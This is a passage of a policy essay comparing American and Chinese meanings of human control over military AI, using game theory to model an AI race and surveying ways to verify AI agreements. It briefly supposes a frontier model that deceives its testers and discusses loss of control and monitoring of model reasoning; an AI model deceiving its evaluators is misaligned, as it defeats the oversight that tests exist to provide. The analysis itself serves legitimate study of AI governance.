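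But the talk of human control began before that visit, and much of it is for Chinese readers. Framework 3.0 contains guidelines for the people who develop, install and run AI systems. TC260 plainly wanted foreigners to read it, since it comes with an English translation, but that is a lot of technical detail to write only to impress them. Siddiqui and colleagues left international declarations out of their comparison to study what each country told its own people, and they still found Chinese concern about dangerous AI.

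Emphasizing safety would also be a strange way to win over developing countries, which mostly want access to AI, and China seems to know this. Its July 2026 plan for international cooperation has eight parts, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). One is about safety governance, while others offer data, computing power, open-source software and training.

The charge that Beijing wants to slow the United States is harder to dismiss. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, as one would expect if it wanted limits only on its rival. But a government that wanted no limits at all would be expected to object too, and Trump claims that China, like him, wants to leave AI alone.

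Beijing, in turn, suspects that American talk of safety is meant to contain China. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down for safety's sake, but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". To Beijing, a slowdown that keeps America ahead, combined with a ban on selling China the best chips, could easily look like containment. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

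Amodei does not speak for the American government, whose President has mocked such warnings. The Trump administration openly defends its chip controls on other grounds, so it has little need to use safety as a pretext. A slowdown would also have drawbacks for American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in September that they were slowing their own development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But Roytburg points out that a few rich laboratories could most easily do the extensive testing these companies propose, so Chinese developers of open models have reason to be wary.

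Neither suspicion shows that the fears are insincere. A government can worry about AI and still prefer the safety rules that hurt its rival most. We can judge how much it worries by what it will give up. If Beijing held back a leading Chinese model because the model had deceived its testers, or Washington warned Beijing of a flaw that American spies could have used, that would be much better evidence of concern than another statement about human control.

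## Do both countries mean the same by human control of weapons?

The American and Chinese governments both say that people must stay in charge of weapons, but neither requires a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon assesses whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force, and it does most of this before a weapon enters service. Chinese diplomats put more emphasis on whether someone can stop a weapon once it is running. Many weapons would pass both tests, but the results can differ when a weapon loses contact with its operators.

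### The Pentagon's standard

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American rule on autonomous weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. Neither version explains which levels are appropriate, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, so the department can require close supervision of one weapon and very little of another. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the first version, noted in a commentary for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, that the phrase had become a central part of the American position at the UN.

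Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, though many people believe it does.

The directive instead sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. A weapon that picks its own targets once switched on counts as autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, which may be a specific group, such as a single formation of tanks. Choosing a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, doesn't count as operator selection.

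Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. At the first stage, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the weapon is designed to stay within the time and area its commander intends, and to stop the engagement or request operator input if it can't. They also consider the danger to anyone who is not a target, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second stage, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials check the test results, the training and the final legal review. Operators must have clear procedures for switching off the weapon's functions.

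Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend ships, bases or vehicles by shooting at objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to systems that are not weapons, and it does not bind the CIA, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

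So the Pentagon can have almost any autonomous weapon that these officials approve. When the revised directive came out, Breaking Defense (2023) found it unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through the senior review. It quoted the arms control expert Michael Klare, who thought the clearer procedure was meant to give project managers a "green light". It also reported that Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive is still a firmer check than anything in the REAIM texts, because American officers have to obey it.

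### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued a strategy to make it an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but the strategy doesn't name it, so it is unclear whether the board could waive the directive's senior review.

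Hegseth also changed what "responsible AI" means inside the Pentagon. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he used the term for models without ideological "tuning" or supplier limits on lawful military use. He kept the term, although Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy would eliminate. An American official could therefore endorse another declaration on responsible military AI and mean something that most of the other endorsers would not recognise.

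In June President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. Much of the memorandum concerns who those people are. It places control with the chain of command and requires that no supplier be able to disable or alter a system that troops depend on unless the government approves.

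The law firm Crowell & Moring suggested in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could bring a major change in autonomous weapons policy. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers updating the existing definitions. The update was due on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

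Meanwhile the Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to use these weapons. Peniston (2026) reported at the end of September in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

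### China's five conditions

China does not seem to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The clearest statement of its position is a diplomatic document, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the UN talks on these weapons. China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by treaty and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

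- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill
- autonomy, meaning that no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- no way to stop it once it has started
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

The proposed ban covers only weapons with "all of the five" features, which makes it very narrow. A drone that hunts people in a city without supervision and often mistakes civilians for soldiers would fall outside the ban if it had a working recall button. So would a drone that nobody could recall, if its software never changed. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, because it would endanger the army's own side.

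Gerald Mako similarly argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the test leaves out a wide range of weapons, many of which China is developing, and that some of these could still break the laws of war. He found the criteria unchanged in China's contributions through 2025. *China's Position on Autonomous Weapons* shows that China had already listed the same five criteria in 2018, before the working paper.

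China defines an acceptable weapon as one that may be highly autonomous but is "always under human control", which includes obeying the laws of war and allowing people to suspend it "at any time". Some weapons fit neither this definition nor China's definition of an unacceptable weapon. For example, an armed underwater drone that is out of contact for a day isn't acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it isn't unacceptable either if it attacks only warships and doesn't learn. China did not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither definition, and it would let each country choose its own measures for regulating the acceptable ones.

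The working paper is weaker evidence of practice than the American directive because China wrote it for other governments, whereas the directive was the Pentagon's instruction to its own officers. Mako notes that Beijing reveals very little about how it reviews new weapons.

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized" warfare for fighting in which AI does much of the work of finding targets, planning and attacking. An analysis of such weapons from the Stanley Center (2020), an American peace and security organisation, described autonomous attack as "usually the last option", because the machines of the time had little intelligence. According to the analysis, fighting between autonomous weapons would become commonplace as sensors and algorithms improved. In cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, where armies jam and deceive each other's radios and radars, people could "only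 rely on" machines. This is one account and not official doctrine. But if Chinese commanders think this way, they keep people in charge partly because the machines are not yet good enough, and that reason has weakened since 2020.

### Three weapons under both policies

| Weapon | American policy | Chinese position | Is a human involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's missile defence that fires automatically | Allowed without senior review | Acceptable if the crew can stop it | Yes in switching it on and supervising it, no in each shot |
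| A drone swarm that picks targets in a set area | Allowed with two senior approvals or a waiver | Acceptable if people can suspend it at any time | Yes in setting the area, no in choosing each target |
| An AI system that recommends targets faster than staff can check | Allowed, normally without senior review | Probably outside the proposed ban | Yes in every approval, but perhaps only formally |

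A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so its crew sets the defences to fire by themselves. A rule that required approval for each shot could leave the crew defenceless. A person still decides to switch the system on and can switch it off, though perhaps not before it has fired. The Pentagon classes such a system as an autonomous weapon but exempts it from senior review if an operator supervises it and it fires at objects rather than people. China's working paper asks governments to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. A missile defence is defensive and used against equipment, which makes it easier to accept on both counts.

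The swarm is a harder case. Suppose a commander marks an area on a map and sends forty drones to destroy any rocket launchers there in the next two hours. The commander has specified only a type of target, so the drones are autonomous under the American directive, and the three officials would have to approve them twice. They would want evidence that the swarm stays inside the area and stops after two hours. If the drones could attack only a particular column of launchers that an operator had selected, they would be semi-autonomous and would not need this review.

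For China, the swarm can be acceptable if the commander can call it back at any moment. If the enemy jams the radio link, nobody can suspend the drones, and they meet neither of China's two definitions. The American directive calls for ways to deactivate a weapon but does not require constant contact, so a swarm that stays within its limits may continue without it. On paper, China's standard for an acceptable weapon is stricter in this case, although no public evidence shows that its armed forces apply it.

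Either government could truthfully report that a human was involved, because an officer chose the area, the time and the type of target. But nobody chose the particular launcher or checked for civilians beside it.

A system that recommends targets might not count as a weapon. It could read drone video and intercepted signals and give staff a list of targets for other weapons to attack. The American directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Even when such software is part of a weapon, the directive classes it as semi-autonomous if it only suggests and ranks targets and an operator selects them. China defines autonomy as the absence of human intervention at every stage, so an officer who clicks "approve" is enough to keep the system out of the ban.

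Suppose the system lists 300 targets in a ten-hour shift and one officer has to decide on them all, which leaves two minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the officer can check 60 and must either approve the other 240 on trust or let them go. Unlike with the ship or the swarm, a human is involved in every attack, but may add almost nothing.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right. The issue is becoming urgent because one of Hegseth's projects is to develop AI agents for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it).

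### Anthropic's refusal

American policy largely lets the armed forces decide how much human supervision weapons should have. In 2026 one of their suppliers tried to limit that freedom by contract.

The Defense Department began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in military operations in 2024. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government rejected any restrictions. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard one of the resulting cases, said Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted his decision. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems.

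Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, it argued that the department was punishing it for protected speech, as Parloff (2026) reported from a July hearing. Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation there on 27 August. In Washington, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the other. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering in how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that they upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it.

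Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

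The Pentagon's supporters argue that an army cannot depend on a product whose maker decides which lawful missions it may serve. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier who keeps control over lawful uses makes operations uncertain. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic replies that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Trump's June memorandum has since made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

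The dispute is strong evidence that Washington will not let a company limit its use of autonomous weapons. It is much weaker evidence that Washington wants no limits, because the Pentagon still has its own directive and can reasonably argue that governments should make these rules. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and Trump has told it to. A Chinese diplomat could fairly conclude that, apart from the laws of war, most American limits on these weapons last only as long as the Pentagon wants them. An American could conclude the same about China, which wants each country to choose its own measures.

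### Where the two meanings overlap

The two governments agree most clearly on the largest decisions. Both accept that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both could probably also accept Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding, that no major operation should start without a human. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how this would work. Such promises require the two armies to give up little, because their leaders want to make these decisions themselves.

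Neither policy forbids automatic missile defence or covers cyber operations. The American directive excludes cyber weapons by name, and China's working paper covers only weapons platforms with a lethal payload. An agreement based on these documents' idea of human control would therefore not apply to cyberattacks, the AI danger that most clearly worries both governments.

The two countries' meanings differ once an operation is under way. An American commander may let an approved weapon keep operating without contact, while a Chinese commander who followed the working paper would have to be able to suspend it. China would ban one class of autonomous weapon by treaty, though there may be no weapons in that class. In Geneva in November, the United States resisted negotiating binding rules. For "human control" to cover individual strikes, the two governments would have to agree on how much time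 and information a person needs before approving a target, and whether a weapon may keep attacking when nobody can contact it.

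## When would restraint make sense for a rival, and could it be checked?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on what human control means, either might expect the other to cheat and gain from it. A declaration could be enough if both would rather hold back together than win a dangerous race, and each believes the other. If each would rather win, they need checks and a penalty for cheating. The two governments could probably check large data centres within a few years if they paid for the tools, but checking how armies use AI would be much harder.

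### The case against holding back

Suppose the United States delayed its best new model for a year of safety tests and China didn't delay its own. China might take the lead and gain the commercial and military advantages that come with it. The world would be little safer, because an equally dangerous model would exist anyway.

Sceptics of AI diplomacy find this argument decisive, and senior American officials take it seriously. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of frontier AI became intolerable, he said he didn't know and asked in return, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies also wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive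 pressure" not to slow down alone.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work). A country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure, and if safety work slows progress, each country does as little of it as it can. The formula leaves out the risk of a disaster that would harm both countries, because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control of AI as a future one. A government that thought loss of control was likely to happen soon would need a formula that includes that risk.

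### When both would rather hold back

Game theorists study choices like this by scoring each outcome. The scores below are illustrative. "Restrain" could mean keeping to an agreed limit on training until a model has passed its tests, and "race" could mean ignoring the limit.

| Outcome for one government | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 3 |
| It races and the rival restrains | 3 | 5 |
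| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It restrains and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, each government likes joint restraint best. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains this with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one might still chase a rabbit because he doubts that the others will stay at their posts.

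For restraint to be at least as good a choice as racing, a government must believe its rival is at least two-thirds likely to restrain. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. A government that restrains can expect a payoff of 4p + 0(1 − p), or 4p, and one that races can expect 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

A government that puts the chance at 60% should therefore race, even though it would prefer joint restraint. If a declaration raised its estimate to 70%, it should choose restraint. In this game, a declaration can change what a government does even without inspectors, and a hostile speech can lead it to race by lowering its estimate.

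The threshold also depends on how badly a government suffers if it restrains alone. If that outcome scored 1 instead of 0, the required probability would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Jervis thinks this fear of exploitation drives rivalry more than anything else. He cites the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Americans now disagree about AI in much the same way. A lead of several months would give the United States time to see whether China kept its word, but China has no lead to protect it.

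A leading country could make restraint less frightening for its rival by showing that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling game in which a state tries to convince a rival that it would respect the rival's sovereignty even after building AI powerful enough to override that sovereignty. If the rival isn't convinced, it may attack first. Reassurance is difficult because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. For example, an American model that finds flaws in American software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in Chinese software.

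### Would either government believe a promise?

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talk would help even in some assurance games. In the game above, a government that intends to race still wants its rival to show restraint, because it then scores 3 instead of 2. It would therefore promise restraint whether or not it meant to keep its word. *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". A promise would be more informative if racing scored the same whatever the rival did, because a government that meant to race would then have no reason to lie.

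Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested this with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Pairs played one of two games for money, ten times each, always with a new partner. Both games offered a safer choice and a risky one that paid best if both players made it. In one game the safer choice paid the same whatever the partner did, and in the other it paid more if the partner took the risk. In some groups, players could first announce their intentions but didn't have to keep to them.

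Without announcements, nearly everyone settled on the safer choice in both games. Announcements helped a great deal in the game where players had no reason to lie. People who said they would take the risk did so 87% of the time, and pairs reached the best outcome in 70% of rounds, compared with 2% without announcements. In the game where they had a reason to lie, people kept their word only 45% of the time, and pairs reached the best outcome in 18.5% of rounds, up from 5.5%. Even when both players had promised to take the risk, they did so less than half the time.

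That would not be enough for the two governments in the assurance game, who need a probability of 2/3. Strangers playing for a few pounds are a poor stand-in for states, which meet repeatedly and have reputations. Still, talk helped somewhat even in the harder game, so Aumann's view seems too strong. A declaration that a government can endorse without giving anything up probably raises a rival's estimate of that probability a little, and one that comes with a concession, such as opening a data centre to visitors, should raise it more.

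### When racing always pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival holds back, a government scores 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government should therefore race whatever it expects its rival to do. Both governments reason this way and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because a government that fully believed its rival's promise would still score more by racing.

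The sceptics are therefore right about declarations if the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. That depends a good deal on how dangerous the winner's own AI would be. Suppose that joint restraint scores 3, while racing alone scores 5 if the AI stays under control and 0 if it doesn't. Once the risk of losing control exceeds 40%, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) looks for cost thresholds of this kind in a model where two states choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the danger is already great enough to make the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. In their view, even checks that are far from perfect could make cooperation possible, because they would mainly serve to establish some initial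 trust.

Nobody knows the true risk of losing control, so a government that wants to race can always choose an estimate that justifies it.

### How good would the checks have to be?

Rivals can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to play it many times. Suppose two governments play once a year, and each values a payoff next year at d times the same payoff now, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In each year that one government cheats, the other has a probability q of catching it. Once a government is caught, both race forever.

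A government that cheats gains 2 at once, because it scores 5 and not 3. If the rival catches it, it scores 1 and not 3 in every later year. Counted from today, this loss is 2(d + d² + d³ + …), which equals 2d/(1 − d). Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, and therefore q ≥ (1 − d)/d.

For a patient government with d = 0.9, q, the chance of catching a cheat each year, has to be at least 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. With d = 0.6, it has to be at least 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If d is below 0.5, even certain detection won't deter cheating, because the immediate gain is worth more than everything the cheat would lose later.

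A government can reasonably have a low d. It may value next year at 0.9 but think there is a one-in-three chance that somebody will have won the race by then, so that no penalty would matter. Its effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6, and the checks have to be six times as good as they would at 0.9. If both sides know exactly when the race will end, cooperation fails from the start. Each would cheat in the last round, so neither has a reason to show restraint in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

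Faster checks and responses can make up for some of this. If the two governments checked and responded every month, about a 4% chance of being caught each month, or 41% over a year, would be enough to deter the impatient government, because it would have less time to gain from cheating before the penalty began. The formula also assumes that there are no false alarms. With real monitors, one mistaken reading could end the agreement for good, so negotiators would want a milder penalty for a first suspicion, and they would then need better detection to deter cheating.

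Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a deadline to the prisoner's dilemma. In this model, a leading country and a rival six months behind both pause, and either may secretly restart. A country that cheats scores 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it doesn't, while one that complies scores 2.5 before subtracting the cost of monitoring. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But the leader must also detect the follower's cheating early enough to restart its own research before the follower overtakes it. The leader has 12 months to do this at the start of the pause but fewer than six two years later, because both countries keep adding chips, which would make a secret programme run faster.

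The shorter the time, the more monitoring it takes to deter a cheat. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile for nearly 32 months, while doubling it means neither country would agree to pause. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the original cost. Gan invented the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Still, the example gives a reason to develop cheap checks early and suggests that an agreement would be harder to keep if China closed the gap in chips.

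Extreme danger can also weaken the penalty for cheating. When Gan set the risk of catastrophe in a full race at 80%, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating. Its threat to resume the race was not credible until months of safety research had made racing less deadly. Jervis calls a game with this order of preferences Chicken, which is dangerous because each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down.

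### What the race itself does to safety

Governments and companies in a race also decide how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner skipped, the more likely a disaster is. All the teams in a race have the same level of enmity, meaning how much each would mind another team's success.

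In one case, capability and precautions matter equally for two teams, and each would find the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the formulas give a 50% risk of disaster. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. The two-team risk falls to zero if each team finds the other's victory only half as bad as a disaster. Friendlier relations can therefore reduce the danger without any rule about AI, which is one argument for holding a dialogue even if it achieves little else.

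The model also finds that the risk rises to 67% when the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival skips precautions to stay ahead. This complicates the case for transparency. The model is simple and doesn't include an agreement that the teams could check, but it suggests that checks should show whether a rival is keeping a promise without revealing exactly how good its AI models are.

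### Could the threat of sabotage replace trust?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to restrain a race without an agreement. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one power came close to building an AI that threatened its rivals, they could sabotage the project with spies, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Expecting this, no power would start such a project. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon exist and is not recommending attacks.

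In the prisoner's dilemma, MAIM would reduce the 5 that a government scores for racing alone. If successful sabotage cut that score to 1, a government would prefer joint restraint if it thought sabotage was more likely than not to succeed. Neither side would need to trust the other's word.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, share the aim of avoiding a race but object that MAIM's threats could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. A government would also have to know how close its rival was to superintelligence and which projects counted as a threat. It might mistake a large civilian data centre for a superintelligence project, or miss a real one. MAIM therefore requires much of the same information as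 an agreement with checks, but each side would have to collect it by spying.

### Which game do the governments think they are in?

Vance's question about a Chinese pause fits an assurance game slightly better than a prisoner's dilemma, where the answer wouldn't matter because America should race either way. The question may also have been a polite way to avoid the subject. Other American evidence points towards racing. In his order to the Pentagon, Hegseth put the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted in September. Someone who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to think winning would be worse than joint restraint. A president who was also confident of winning might prefer to race, and then no system of checks would make an agreement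 attractive.

Xi's insistence on human control sounds more like an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to. But China is also trying to catch up as fast as it can. A government that wanted joint restraint but expected America to race would behave the same way as one that wanted to win, so we can't tell from China's conduct which it is.

Officials may also fail to consider restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. A plan subtitled "Winning the Race" makes it easy for officials to overlook mutual restraint in the same way.

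The two governments' incentives for restraint probably differ by subject. Each benefits from keeping people in control of its nuclear weapons and keeping criminals away from its best models, whatever the other does. Declarations come most easily on subjects like these, where neither side is tempted to do otherwise. The speed of frontier research and the autonomy of weapons in fast combat look much more like a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off showing restraint but each has an incentive not to.

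### What is there to count?

AI models are harder to inspect than missiles. Missiles are large and take months to build, and each one costs about as much as the last, so an arms control inspector can count them. An AI model is a file, and anyone who has it can make a thousand copies in an afternoon, move them on a disk and retrain any of them for a new purpose. An inspector can learn little about what the model can do by looking at the file from outside.

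Governments also cannot simply ban the dangerous kind of AI. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

Most proposals therefore concentrate on the computers. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the electricity and cooling to run them. Very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to print them, and that only three firms make their high-speed memory. Governments could track each new chip from the factory to the data centre and, in the worst case, stop production.

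Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. They think satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about ten megawatts, enough for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because of its unusual cooling equipment. In one sample, a program that searched satellite images found every site of that size but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

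Researchers can trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could reduce the untraced chips to roughly a million. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be hard to conceal. Detection gets harder every year because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips, so inspectors have to look for smaller sites.

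Even perfect control of training would do little to prevent misuse of models that people can already download. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so counting data centres would not stop a criminal gang from using a copy of an open-weight model. Chip-based checks are better suited to slowing the development of frontier models than to preventing misuse. Both governments say they want to prevent misuse, but neither has agreed to slow frontier development.

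### Military AI and the problem of secrets

Inspectors could visit a civilian data centre if its owner wanted to prove compliance, but an army has many reasons to keep them out. Its targeting software may need only a few servers inside a base, and a drone carries its model on board. Inspectors could watch a drone swarm stop when it lost its radio link, but engineers might install different software afterwards. A monitor on a chip cannot show whether the officer who approved a target had time to think. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military sites, because this would make later checks much more difficult. They also advise governments to start recording the locations of chips before any agreement exists.

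Monitoring can harm the country that allows it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a deal is possible only if monitoring reveals enough for one side to catch the other cheating, but not enough to give it a military advantage. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the obstruction made it look guilty. Limits on large warships between the world wars were easier because spies could verify them without inspections.

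Restraint in AI may be unusually hard to check. An inspector who could read a Chinese military model might learn which targets it looks for and how to deceive it. At a commercial laboratory, the same access could reveal training methods worth billions of dollars. But an inspector standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about what it is calculating, so an agreement could give the inspector tools that reveal the answer to one question and nothing else. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that would let one country run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. Some recent Nvidia chips can already do a limited version of this for less sensitive work. Protecting a frontier model from a rival's intelligence service would take much more investment.

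### How ready are the tools?

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative breakthroughs. Some checks would work with existing hardware, and Harack and colleagues thought that rules for AI in data centres could become checkable within a few years with serious effort. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

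Recomputation is one of the more developed ideas. A device called a network tap copies the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. The checker picks some samples, runs the declared program on the same inputs and compares the results. If a site that claims to be answering customers' questions is secretly training a model, the results should not match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reported in mid-2026 that the company was building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo sells this kind of engineering and so has an interest in sounding optimistic, but its account of the pilots is fairly modest.

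A rival might suspect that the chips contain a back door. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that controls all the information moving in and out of a site, so that the two sides would not need to trust the same chips. The design might, for example, enforce a rule that developers keep their models' written reasoning readable to people.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2026 |
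|---|---|---|
| Companies' own reports | What developers say their models can do | Already required in some places, but no outsider need confirm them |
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | Works above about ten megawatts |
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go | Practical with so few suppliers, if governments set it up |
| Recomputation | That a site ran the program it declared | A pilot on one rack |
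| Computing on private data | A test result, without the model behind it | Small-scale, for less sensitive work |

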